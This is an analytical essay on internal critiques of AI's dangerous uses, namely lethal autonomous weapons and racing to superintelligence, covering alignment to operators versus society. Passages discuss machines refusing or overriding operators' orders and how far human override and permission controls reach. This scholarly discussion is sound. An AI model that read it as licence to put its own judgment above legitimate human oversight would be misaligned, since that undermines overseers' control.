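# Arguments that turn a technology's claimed benefits against its most dangerous use: the case of AI

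## How the argument works and where it can fail

An internal critique is an argument in which the critic grants an opponent's premises and shows that they count against the opponent's own conclusion. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used it against several dangerous uses of the technology, starting from the benefits its defenders claim. Defenders of armed robots say that they aim and judge better than soldiers do. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, grants this and replies that a robot with such good aim need not kill, because a wound will put an enemy out of action just as well. Advocates of a crash programme to build superhuman AI say that the first country to have it could defeat any rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant this too and reply that it makes the race dangerous, because a rival who foresees defeat has reason to attack before the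 other country succeeds.

Wood writes about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human input. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's, and some existing weapons meet it. For example, many navies use gun turrets that detect and shoot at incoming missiles on their own. Predator and Reaper drones don't meet the definition, because they need a human operator to choose targets.

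Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks, and it is still hypothetical. Its advocates expect it to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead great enough to overcome any rival's forces, including a nuclear deterrent. They conclude that a state must build superintelligence first because a rival's success would be intolerable. Katzke and Futerman call this the racing argument. They say that they assume the premise about military advantage without arguing for it, and they describe their paper as an internal critique.

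### Outside objections and charges of hypocrisy

Most objections to a technology are external, meaning that they rest on a premise its defenders have not accepted. Critics of autonomous weapons, for example, have argued that the software will mistake civilians for fighters, that death by a machine's decision offends human dignity, and that no one can fairly be held responsible for the machine's mistakes. Wood acknowledges that a defender might dismiss these objections, since engineers may fix the software, not everyone shares the intuition about dignity, and other philosophers have answered the worry about blame. An internal critique is harder to dismiss because the defender has already asserted its main premises.

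A charge of hypocrisy sets a person's words against their conduct. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, discusses an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately. Critics call a sportsman barbarous for killing hares and trout for amusement, and he asks why they eat meat. Hitchcock defends the retort as fair within limits, since it obliges the critics to explain how killing for food differs from killing for sport. But the critics may still be right about hunting even if they eat meat. An internal critique compares two things the defender says and doesn't depend on conduct, so it would hold equally against a defender who had never had anything to do with weapons.

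### Where the argument comes from

The method is much older than its present name. Hitchcock traces it back to Aristotle, who distinguished absolute proof from proof relative to a particular person. Later writers in Latin called the relative kind *argumentum ad hominem*, an argument addressed to the person. Today the phrase usually means a personal attack in place of an argument, but Hitchcock finds no hint of that meaning in the older tradition. Galileo used the phrase for deriving an unwelcome conclusion from premises that the opponent accepts and the arguer does not. In 1689 John Locke described the method as pressing someone "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". He considered it a poor source of knowledge, because proving an opponent wrong does not prove the critic right.

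Social philosophers use the term "immanent critique" in a slightly different sense. Stahl's *What is Immanent Critique?* (2013) first describes two familiar ways of criticising a society. External critics judge it by an independent standard, such as a philosopher's theory of justice, while internal critics judge people by standards they already profess. Stahl's example of the second is a country whose foreign-policy makers see themselves as devoted to human rights while its actions show no regard for them. Hegel, Marx and the Frankfurt School, a tradition of German social theory that took shape in the 1930s, had a more ambitious aim. They looked within a society's practices for standards that go beyond what its members do or believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) also treats this as a separate model, but philosophers still argue over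 whether it is one. Rachel Fraser holds that immanent critique cannot carry moral weight, concern society and avoid outside standards all at once. O'Connor, in *The Mechanics of Critique*, answers that its force comes from the practical interests of the people involved.

The arguments about AI do not depend on how that dispute ends, because the critic demands only consistency. Relying on consistency is also their weakness. Stahl points out that when beliefs and actions clash, a demand for consistency does not settle which should change. Stahl adds that people can also do great wrong without being inconsistent.

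The other precursor is the idea of a self-defeating theory, which Parfit (1984) made precise in *Reasons and Persons*. A theory about how to act gives people aims. Parfit calls it directly individually self-defeating when it is certain that anyone who successfully follows it will thereby achieve those aims less well than if they had not. It is directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each person's aims will be achieved less well than if no one had.

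The prisoner's dilemma shows how each person can do better by following a theory even though all do worse if everyone follows it. Two prisoners in separate rooms must decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, each gets two years; if both confess, each gets ten; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets twelve. Confessing saves a prisoner two years whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves ten years instead of two. A game has this structure if each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Many writers describe the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union as a prisoner's dilemma. Parfit doubted that it was one, except perhaps in the case of secret research, because each country could see what the other produced and deployed. Both also faced the choice repeatedly, so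 restraint by one might lead to later restraint by the other.

Parfit also excludes failures caused by incompetence. A thief who steals whenever it looks safe, but keeps getting caught, ends up worse off by pursuing self-interest. Parfit blames this on the thief's incompetence rather than on the theory of self-interest. Likewise, a critic who says that a dangerous use of a technology defeats itself has to show that it does so when it goes as planned. An accident that better management would have prevented is a weaker objection.

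The argument can also fail when what is best for everyone together differs from what is best for each party. In *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, Fullhart (2023) imagines the founder of a commune who draws up a plan of everyone's duties. A critic shows that the members would all live better under a different plan. The founder agrees, but says the plan was only meant to describe what each member ought to do. This doesn't satisfy the others. Fullhart nevertheless argues that such a theory can be consistent and can guide action, and that self-defeat alone is no reason to reject it. If that is right, proving that all countries lose by racing does not yet give any one country a reason to stop. A critic of the race still has to show that stopping is better for that country, given what the others will do.

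### The steps, and a painkiller

Two terms help to set the argument out. The claimed benefit of a technology is the good property that its defenders ascribe to it, such as precision, safety or decisive power. The rationale of a dangerous use is the need that they offer to justify it. With B for the benefit, D for the dangerous use and N for the need, the argument runs:

1. The technology has the claimed benefit B.
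2. The need N justifies the dangerous use D.
3. Either B meets N without D, or B makes D defeat N.
4. So D loses its rationale.

The defender supplies steps 1 and 2. The critic has to supply step 3, and most of the trouble lies there.

For example, a company might advertise that its new painkiller works at a tenth of the usual dose, 50 milligrams instead of 500. It also sells the drug in a 500-milligram tablet, a dose that strains the liver, and defends the tablet by saying that people in pain need relief. Here B is the drug's potency, D is the high-dose tablet and N is relief from pain. A critic replies that if 50 milligrams bring relief, patients can have relief without the high-dose tablet. This reply removes the company's reason for selling the tablet, and it relies on little more than the company's own advertisement.

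The same advertisement can also support the charge that the high-dose tablet is self-defeating. Suppose that too much of a painkiller causes headaches. Taking the usual quantity of a drug ten times as strong as its rivals would then be a bad idea. The company cannot defend the high-dose tablet by praising the drug's strength, because that strength causes the headaches.

Showing that a use is unnecessary counts against it only if the use also does harm. A critic who makes this argument therefore needs a principle against needless harm, and Wood finds one in necessity, the principle in the ethics and law of war that forbids harm serving no military purpose. A critic who argues that the use defeats its own purpose needs no such principle, because the defender already wants that purpose served. But this critic has to compare the results with and without the use. A treatment that often makes patients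 worse may still be better than no treatment, and in that case its defenders have no reason to give it up.

### Why the conclusion is conditional

The critic has shown that if the painkiller is as potent as the company says, the high-dose tablet is pointless. The critic has not tested the drug and may privately think it worthless. Hitchcock regards such arguments as legitimate but of limited force. Whately warned in 1826 that they become fallacious when someone presents the conclusion as established outright, although only this particular opponent is bound to admit it. A patient who never believed the advertisement learns nothing from the critic about whether to take the tablet.

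The critic also needs a single opponent who holds both views. If the company's chemists claim that the drug is potent and its sales staff claim that patients need the large tablet, there may be nobody who believes both. The critic can then embarrass the company, which has to settle on a position, but has not shown that any one person is inconsistent. Likewise, the "defenders" of a technology are often engineers, officials and investors with different opinions.

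According to Hitchcock, an opponent in this position can accept the conclusion, retract a concession or challenge the inference. The company can withdraw the tablet, dispute step 3, or weaken B by saying that 50 milligrams only partly relieve the pain. Weakening B gives the tablet a purpose again, but the company has to give up its advertisement. It also loses whatever else depended on the drug's potency, including a high price or the claim that a small dose spares the liver. Wood sees the same problem for anyone who replies that robots will not be so capable after all, because that reply removes a core premise of the case for lethal robots.

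Defenders sometimes lose little by weakening their claim, though, and critics tend to overstate the loss. The company can sell its drug as long as it is better than the competition, but the critic's case against the tablet requires that a tenth of the dose be enough for people who now take all of it. The company can retreat to a claim between those two and keep both its customers and its tablet, giving up only an exaggeration it didn't need. The retreat does serious damage only where the defender's own case depends on the strong claim.

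### Six tests

Step 3 can fail even when the defender accepts all of B. Six tests detect the main faults: same meaning, degree, timing, holder, other reasons and remaining cases.

An argument passes the *same meaning* test if B is the same property in step 1, where the defender asserts it, and in step 3, where the critic uses it. The company may say that 50 milligrams "work" because patients in a trial could tell the drug from a sugar pill, but the critic needs "work" to mean that the pain goes away. If the meaning has shifted in this way, nothing follows about the tablet. The other faults usually still allow a narrower conclusion.

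The word "aligned" needs care in arguments about AI. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue, but "people" can mean the system's operator or society as a whole. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator even if this harms others, from social alignment, where its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. In plainer terms that draw much the same distinction, an AI is aligned to its operator if it reliably does what those who control it intend, and aligned to humanity if it reliably acts for people's good in general, even against its operator's orders.

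Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference with two invented developers. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the training data, hoping to avoid racial bias. The program picks up traces of race in names, addresses and schools and makes biased choices anyway, so it does not do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a program that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged. It does this well, but it also makes politics on the network much more polarised. Mark finds out and changes nothing, so the program is aligned to its operator but fails socially. Even the narrower kind of alignment, to the operator, is hard to achieve. The operator has to work out what to want and convey it to the system, and the system has to turn it into the right actions; Ted's program went wrong at one of these steps.

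A very powerful AI can have one kind of alignment and entirely lack the other. A dictator's perfectly obedient machine, for example, is aligned only to its operator. Katzke and Futerman write that a democracy would need a superintelligence that puts moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and they compare it to a soldier who refuses an illegal order. A developer who promises obedience has not promised such a system. A critic who grants in step 1 that the developer's AI is "aligned", and then assumes in step 3 that it would refuse bad orders, has changed the meaning of the word. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls the two kinds "intent alignment", where the AI behaves as intended, and "value alignment", where it acts in accordance with "my values". The second label can mislead, because one person's values may be far from everyone's good.

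Suppose the word keeps its meaning but 50 milligrams relieve only 70 per cent of the pain. That may be enough for someone who wants to sleep but too little for someone recovering from surgery. The test of *degree* is whether a partial or probable B is enough for step 3, which depends on how much is needed. The test also applies to charges of self-defeat. Parfit gives the standard way to weigh a risk, which is to multiply each gain or loss by its probability and add the results. Suppose the high-dose tablet helps nine patients in ten and harms the tenth by twice as much as each of the others gains. The expected gain is 9/10 − 2 × 1/10, or seven-tenths of the full benefit, so the tablet is worth taking despite the danger unless a safer option does better. AI systems have never been perfectly aligned, and according to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, nobody knows how much alignment is enough.

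Companies also advertise drugs that they do not have yet. If the potent formula arrives next year, the critic is right about next year's patients, but someone in pain tonight has only the old formula and may need all 500 milligrams of it. The test of *timing* is whether B arrives before people have to choose D. It matters a good deal for AI because so much of the praise concerns what machines will do soon. Wood grants that robots have the necessary skills "or soon could" have them, but an army that buys its weapons before those skills exist does not get the benefit.

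It also matters who has the benefit, because an argument that is right for those who have the technology may be wrong for those who do not. If only one hospital can get the potent drug, its patients can do without the high-dose tablet, but patients elsewhere are still on the old formula and cannot. A general ban on 500-milligram tablets would then do the most harm to people who never had the benefit. Military technology makes this test harder to pass, since a capability that protects one country may be what its neighbour fears.

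Step 4 removes only one rationale, and a dangerous use may have others. For example, the drug might also reduce swelling, but only at 500 milligrams. The critic must then repeat the argument with swelling in place of N. A reason offered only after the first has failed deserves some suspicion, but it may still be a good one. It may also be bad but consistent. If a company admits that it sells the tablet for the money, an internal critic has no inconsistency to point out. Anyone who objects will need a premise from outside the company's own position. Stahl noticed this gap in demands for consistency.

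The last thing to check is the *remaining cases*, those that B does not cover. Perhaps one patient in a hundred has a condition that stops small doses from working. If doctors cannot tell in advance who these patients are, the problem is one of degree, because every patient faces a small chance that the dose will fail. If doctors can tell, there is still a reason to offer the high-dose tablet to those patients, but not to the other 99 percent. That supports prescribing it to a few people, not selling it openly in every pharmacy. Even then, the company would have to show that those few need this particular tablet, since ten small ones taken under a doctor's supervision contain the same 500 milligrams.

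## If a robot can aim so well, does it need to kill?

Much of the moral case for armed robots comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that autonomous robots may eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He does not expect them to behave perfectly, only better than people, whose record he considers dismal.

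### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

A robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a stranger holding what may be a rifle has to decide quickly, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait or move closer for a better look, and if it waits too long, the army loses only a machine. Arkin also expects robots to have sensors better than human eyes and ears, including radar that penetrates walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person can.

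Engineers can also build robots without fear or anger. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, and Arkin cites this as a likely factor when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working beside soldiers might improve the soldiers' conduct, since the robots could report any crimes they observed.

Arkin and Wood both cite a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General on American troops in Iraq to show how badly human soldiers behave. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. Wood reports that 4 percent of soldiers and 7 percent of marines admitted harming a non-combatant unnecessarily, and roughly a tenth of each group admitted damaging property needlessly. Only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines would have reported a comrade for injuring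 or killing an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels, and needless physical violence against non-combatants was seven times more likely when a soldier was angry.

The troops were describing their own behavior, so the true numbers may well be worse, but the survey is not evidence about how robots would behave. Arkin wrote in 2010 that it was too early to tell whether the research would succeed, and he listed distinguishing fighters from civilians as one of the unsolved problems. Arkin (2015) supported a moratorium on developing and deploying such weapons until researchers could show a humanitarian benefit. He would then limit them to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, and to wars between states, where robots would meet fewer civilians.

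### From good aim to a bullet in the knee

Wood even accepts that a war fought by robots would be more ethical than one fought by soldiers, but argues against letting the robots kill. In military usage, a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, so an army can inflict casualties without killing. In a conventional war between states, each army usually tries to inflict enough casualties to make the other government give in. If disabling enemy soldiers achieves this, killing them serves no purpose. Wood holds that such killing is wrong, and that the robot should therefore shoot at the arms, legs or lower torso.

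The robot's expendability matters as much as its aim. A soldier has good reason to aim at the chest, because it is a larger target than a leg and an enemy who is missed or only lightly wounded can shoot back. Neither reason applies to a robot that rarely misses and can be risked under fire.

Wood thinks the case for restraint is stronger when the enemy are insurgents, because they often wear no uniform and the robot may be shooting at a civilian. A state that calls insurgents criminals must try to arrest them and put them on trial. If it would rather kill them, it has to recognise them as ordinary combatants, and then the argument about casualties applies to them as well. Either way, Wood writes, a bullet through the knee will keep an insurgent on the ground until someone can arrest them.

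If robots become good enough, even a shot to the knee would be excessive. Wood ends with a "dream machine" imagined by John Canning, which takes an enemy's rifle, saws it in half with a diamond-tipped saw and hands back the pieces. Wood thinks such a machine is at least decades away, but the example makes clear that Wood objects only to the killing and would welcome autonomous weapons that could win without it.

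### What the law forbids

Wood also finds the principle of necessity in treaties. Article 35.2 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 bans exploding bullets, and a Hague declaration of 1899 bans bullets that expand or flatten in the body. These older bans rest on reasoning close to Wood's, that disabling a soldier is enough for victory, so a bullet that makes death inevitable causes suffering with no military purpose. Wood adds that both declarations reflect customary law and therefore bind every state.

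Words like "superfluous" give weapons designers little guidance. In 1997 the SIrUS project, a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), proposed medical criteria instead. Under one of them, a weapon causes superfluous injury if more than 25 percent of its victims die in the field or more than 5 percent die in hospital. This was a proposal, not a treaty rule, and a robot that shot 100 soldiers could kill 28 of them and still stay within both limits. Twenty-five could die in the field, and if the other 75 all reached hospital, three more could die there.

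A robot that aimed at heads and chests and seldom missed would probably be much deadlier. Wood points out that it could raise deaths in the field far above what is now normal, and that this alone might make it illegal. If so, the accuracy its defenders praise would be a legal argument against it.

Whether the law applies in this way depends on a distinction between weapons and their use. The bans on bullets concern the bullet, whoever fires it. Wood accepts that they do not oblige a soldier with an ordinary rifle to aim at the leg. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, complains that critics of autonomous weapons blur this distinction, since only a prohibition on the weapon itself makes it illegal as such. (IHL is international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war.)

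Suppose a robot fires ordinary bullets at people's chests. Wood would treat the aiming program as part of the weapon, because engineers write it before any battle, much as they design a bullet. A lawyer for the army could answer that the program is just an instruction about where to shoot, and that soldiers may lawfully shoot at the chest. Wood's later work with Lundgren, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), gives the lawyer some support, because it says that lethality generally depends on how people use a system and that even a household hammer can be lethal. But it also keeps a category of systems "designed to be lethal", which Wood's argument needs. If an army can switch the robot's aim from chests to legs by changing a setting, however, the comparison with an exploding bullet is less convincing.

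Article 36 of the same protocol gives Wood an argument that avoids this problem. It requires states to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Wood infers that a state must first show that lethal programming brings a significant military advantage. Article 36 does require a review, but it sets no standard of proof, and a government's lawyers could be satisfied with much less than Wood wants. Wood also concedes that if lethal robots proved to be better fighters, necessity would not be an objection to them.

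### Asking a person first

Killing may sometimes be necessary. Wood proposes that in those cases the robot request permission from a human supervisor before it shoots to kill. It would use non-lethal force autonomously and become semi-autonomous only for the decision to kill. Defenders of lethal autonomy would then have to show both that killing is sometimes necessary and that a person cannot make the decision.

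Air combat may be too fast for a robot to ask a human for permission before using lethal force. Wood answers that an aircraft could ask when it first detects the enemy, and that human handlers could more generally give "blanket permissions" for whatever force the robot judges appropriate. If nobody replies in time, the robot may still act, but not in a way it expects to kill.

Starting a robot in a non-lethal mode loses most of its value as a safeguard if an officer gives the robot blanket permission to kill as soon as it is running. From then on, it behaves just like a robot that was free to kill from the moment it was switched on. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, and that this person must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. The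 ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. By that standard, permission to shoot down four aircraft now approaching a ship could be a real human decision, but permission to kill as needed during a week's patrol could not.

Blanket permissions also conflict with Wood's reply to another objection, where Wood argues that robots can't make moral and legal judgments about how much force to use. A robot with a blanket permission would have to make those judgments. Wood would do better to keep only narrow permissions, though this would give up some of the speed that blanket ones were supposed to preserve.

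### Minimum force, missiles and the right to shoot soldiers

That other objection comes from someone who accepts most of the argument but wants robots to use the minimum of force, which will sometimes mean killing. Wood considers this position easier to defend in theory but very hard to apply. In a fast fight with patchy information, the least harmful option is hard to identify, and weighing harms against benefits takes moral judgment. Until robots can do this reliably, a cautious army would have to make them non-lethal anyway.

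This advice is sensible, but it is hard to justify for a critic who has granted the defenders' claims. One of those claims, in Wood's own summary, is that robots will be able to act with a minimum of force. If so, an army could leave them to kill only when they must. A critic who doubts this is resting the case against lethal robots on a doubt about the technology, so the critique is no longer purely internal.

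Another objection is that many autonomous weapons fire missiles such as the Hellfire, which can't be used in a non-lethal way. Wood replies that a state would still have to show why the machine must fire without human approval. Wood adds that a Hellfire costs about $117,000 and a rifle round costs cents, so an army could afford many small drones with light arms, which might also be more useful in cities. The price comparison proves little, however, because a rifle can't replace a missile against a bunker, and a bullet from a cheap drone can also kill.

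The most serious legal objection is that soldiers are allowed to shoot enemy combatants simply because they are combatants. Wood answers that the attack must also further some military end. Wood argues that permitting any harm that brings some advantage would revive *Kriegsraison*, the German doctrine that military need overrides the laws of war, which the Nuremberg trials rejected. But the right to attack combatants is much narrower than that doctrine, because it does not permit harming anyone else. Killing an enemy soldier also serves a military end, since a dead soldier cannot fight. Wood needs a stricter principle, that killing is wrong whenever a less harmful act would achieve as much.

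Lawyers had already argued over whether human soldiers must avoid killing when it is unnecessary. In its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, the ICRC said that force, even against a lawful target, must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. Ryan Goodman, an American legal scholar, argued in 2013 that the law of war sometimes requires soldiers to capture an enemy when killing is plainly unnecessary. Michael Schmitt replied that there is no such general duty and that enemy fighters remain lawful targets until they surrender or are otherwise out of the fight. In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher similarly describe the law as a balance between military necessity and humanity that was never meant to ensure a "fair fight".

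Ethicists also disagree about what necessity means. The military ethicist Chapa (2025) takes it to mean choosing the option that causes the least harm, but notes that this is disputed. Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo argued in 2022 that necessity includes a requirement to use minimal force, and that writers on autonomous weapons had neglected this requirement.

One practical reason to resist a duty to capture is that soldiers would have to risk their lives to spare an enemy. A robot can take that risk for them. So even if Goodman's duty applies only where capture is easy and safe, robots as good as the ones Arkin hopes for would make such cases much more common. That removes a good reason for wanting the law to stay permissive, though it doesn't settle what the law is.

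### Legs, wounds and tanks

Wood says little about whether a robot could do this. His evidence that one could aim at limbs is that AI recognises images better than people and has matched human players in computer war games. Neither task involves hitting the knee of someone who is running, crouching behind a wall or lying flat with only head and shoulders in view.

Aiming better than a soldier may also not be enough for a robot to avoid killing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that its shot at the chest has a 90 percent chance of putting an enemy out of action and its shot at the leg has a 60 percent chance. If each shot is independent, two shots at the leg succeed 84 percent of the time and three about 94 percent, so the robot needs three shots at the leg to match one at the chest. The delay is acceptable if the robot is fighting alone, but if it is protecting soldiers or hostages, they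 may die while it fires the extra shots, and every miss may hit someone else.

A wounded fighter may not stay out of the war. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) admits that someone with a shattered knee can still help an insurgency, but thinks it unlikely that such a person would keep fighting. That underrates what people can do from the ground. Wood explains that even a badly wounded enemy who goes on fighting remains a lawful target. Some of the wounded will also recover and return, which gives an army in a long war a reason to prefer killing. But a wounded soldier needs transport and medical care that a dead one does not, so wounding may burden the enemy more in the short run. Which effect is larger will depend on the war, and Wood offers no figures.

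The argument also barely applies to weapons that attack tanks, ships and aircraft. According to the ICRC, armies today generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Wood likewise notes in a 2026 article that wars between well-matched states often centre on destroying equipment. Such attacks can kill the crew, and a torpedo cannot be aimed to wound rather than kill, as a bullet can be aimed at the knee. An autonomous weapon might sometimes cripple a vehicle and spare the people inside, but a tank that cannot move may still be able to shoot.

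So the argument applies mainly to robots that shoot at people, and the ICRC's account suggests these are still unusual. The argument may matter more in future, because the ICRC also sees armies broadening the range of targets. Other critics want limits that go further. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the campaign group Article 36 (named after the treaty provision), calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people but says even this would not be enough.

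### Soldiers who cannot fight back

A year after Wood's paper, Umbrello and Wood argued for a similar conclusion on different grounds in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*. The law already forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people who have surrendered, people too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, and people "in the power" of the enemy. They argued that this last group should include more people than lawyers usually assume.

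Umbrello and Wood imagine a column of tanks that meets a platoon of foot soldiers in the desert. The soldiers have no visible way to call for help, and their small arms can't harm the tanks. Umbrello and Wood therefore consider them out of the fight, even though they are healthy and armed. The soldiers would still be in the fight if the tanks were escorting infantry, because they could then kill someone. As autonomous weapons improve, more and more soldiers will be as powerless against them as the platoon is against the tanks, and attacking those soldiers would be unlawful unless they resist or try to escape. This turns the defenders' praise against them even more directly than the argument about knees does, because the machine's superiority makes its targets immune from attack.

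One difficulty is that armies always try to strike enemies who cannot strike back, and the law lets them bomb barracks and supply trains. Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct response to the example of a train carrying tanks to the front. Wood has since rejected the wide reading on which the argument depends. In the 2026 article, Wood argues that no enemy is truly defenceless unless detained or incapacitated, and that even overwhelming firepower leaves soldiers free to keep fighting.

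The rest of that article is also much more favourable to autonomous weapons. It argues that the law cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future systems, and that machines can already recognise uniforms and common gestures of surrender. None of this strictly contradicts the 2020 paper, which favoured autonomous weapons if they were not lethal, and Lundgren and Wood still cite that paper for the case against designing such weapons to kill. But the 2026 article treats attacks on enemy soldiers by autonomous weapons as lawful in principle and does not propose shooting them in the leg instead. It mentions a 2024 article by Ido Rosenzweig that rethinks combatants' right to life during war, but sets the issue aside.

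### The power to refuse an order

If Arkin is right that a machine can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, it could refuse orders to fire on the unlawful ones. He made part of this point in 2015, when he asked readers to consider machines "deciding when not to fire" and gave the example of a smarter cruise missile.

Instead of building an autonomous weapon, engineers could put the same judgment into a weapon that a person aims and fires, where it would only block shots. Galliott, in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposes AI that averts attacks on protected sites, protected symbols and people signalling surrender. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) applies a similar idea to guns, with an AI that works out whether firing would be ethical. A machine that can only block attacks may achieve the aim of protecting civilians without choosing whom to kill.

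This arrangement protects civilians better because an unlawful shot now requires two mistakes. If soldiers would wrongly fire on ten civilians in a thousand encounters, and the machine blocks eight of those shots, two civilians are in danger instead of ten. The machine will also block some lawful shots, and a soldier may die as a result. Arkin could answer that this is why he wants expendable robots. But a remote-controlled robot is just as expendable, and it can have the same safety catch. The remaining case for letting the machine start attacks is mostly speed and the ability to work without a radio link. Heller (2023) lists speed among the military attractions of autonomous weapons, along with precision and the protection of one's own forces.

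The safety catch can also be less capable than the autonomous weapon, because it helps even if it recognises only obvious cases, such as a marked hospital. A robot that chooses its own human targets has to handle hard cases too. The ICRC warns that someone laying down a rifle to surrender may look, to a sensor, much like someone about to raise it, and that states disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate. Wood replied in 2026 that the law protects only those who express surrender clearly. That lowers the standard for the robot, but it still has to recognise clear signals in smoke and confusion.

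A second version of the argument concerns obedience. In 2005 Gordon Johnson, a Pentagon official quoted in *Warfare* (2026), praised robots because "They don't forget their orders." An army that also promises lawful robots has to decide what they will do when an order is illegal. If they obey, they are aligned only to their operator, and the legal rules built into them protect nobody from a criminal commander, but if they refuse, they are less obedient than Johnson's praise implies.

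The army can escape this dilemma by letting people stop the robot but not force it to fire. Arkin wants humans to be able to override the machine, which is compatible with letting the robot refuse orders as long as the override cannot cancel a refusal. The argument therefore does not show that obedient and lawful robots are impossible. Their defenders must still say whether obedience or lawfulness comes first, and commanders may object to a robot that can refuse their orders.

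### How far the argument succeeds

Wood's main argument only just passes the test of *same meaning*. Most of what Arkin praises is judgment about whom to shoot and when to hold fire, whereas Wood's argument depends on marksmanship, the ability to choose which part of the body to hit. Arkin does mention "higher precision", but only in a list of other military benefits, for which he cites a 2005 report by Guetlein for the US Naval War College. Wood cites the same report for the claim that machines aim better than people. The argument therefore works against someone who believes robots can offer both. Arkin may still be a poor choice of opponent, because he says he is against lethal weapons of any sort and supports research on armed robots for the sake of civilians.

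The objection about *degree* is more damaging to Wood's argument. Defenders promise robots that are better than soldiers, while Wood needs robots that fight as well by wounding as by killing. A robot could easily meet the first standard without meeting the second, and its defenders can admit this without giving up anything that matters to them. *Timing* is also a problem, since Arkin wrote in 2015 that the technology would need medium- to long-term research. Wood's argument does not apply to an army that fields cruder robots before that research is done, but that army cannot use Arkin's moral case to justify them.

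The question of the *holder* leads to an odd result, because if the law requires an army to use the least harmful means it has, the army with the best robots must be the gentlest, while one with clumsy robots may go on killing. Armies might then have a reason not to buy robots that aim better. Defenders also have *other reasons* for lethal force, such as keeping the wounded from returning to battle, and the *remaining cases* include tanks, bunkers and fighters who show only their heads. Wood's request for human permission deals with some of these, provided that the permission is specific.

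There is still a sound argument for making non-lethal force the default. An army whose robots can reliably disable people without killing them, at no extra risk to anyone else, has no good reason to program those robots to kill. An army that claims to have such robots should either make them non-lethal unless a person approves a particular use of lethal force, or explain what killing would add. The moral case for this is good even if Schmitt is right about the law. It falls well short of justifying a general ban on lethal autonomous weapons, because most of those now in use attack objects, and because nobody has yet shown that a robot can win a gunfight by shooting to disable rather than kill.

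## If superintelligence wins wars, is it safe to race for it?

The best-known case for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that the owners of superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find the essence of the view in another of Aschenbrenner's lines, that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most competent people at every cognitive task. Many writers expect superintelligence to follow soon after it.)

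Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wants a coalition of democracies to scale up AI quickly, keep chips away from its adversaries and achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that support it, until even its worst adversaries preferred to take the offer and stop competing. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

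Katzke and Futerman find two assumptions behind the case for racing. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They argue that such an advantage requires a very rapid leap in military capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The other is that states know what superintelligence could do and put their own survival first. Advocates rely on this second assumption when they present an American project as a defence against a Chinese one, because China would not be racing to build superintelligence if it saw no military use for it.

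### A rival's reason to strike

Suppose the United States is a year away from building superintelligence and China knows it. China's leaders care most about their country's survival. Once the Americans have a decisive advantage it will be too late to resist, so if China is going to act, it has to do so before then. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race gives China and Russia a reason to attack the data centres and chip factories the project depends on.

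Such an attack could start a nuclear war, which would be as bad for China as losing the race. But Katzke and Futerman point out that American retaliation would not be certain, and that an attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons.

Governments have felt this temptation before and resisted it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the trailing countries regularly went to war, but this is weak evidence because the players didn't face the real consequences of war.

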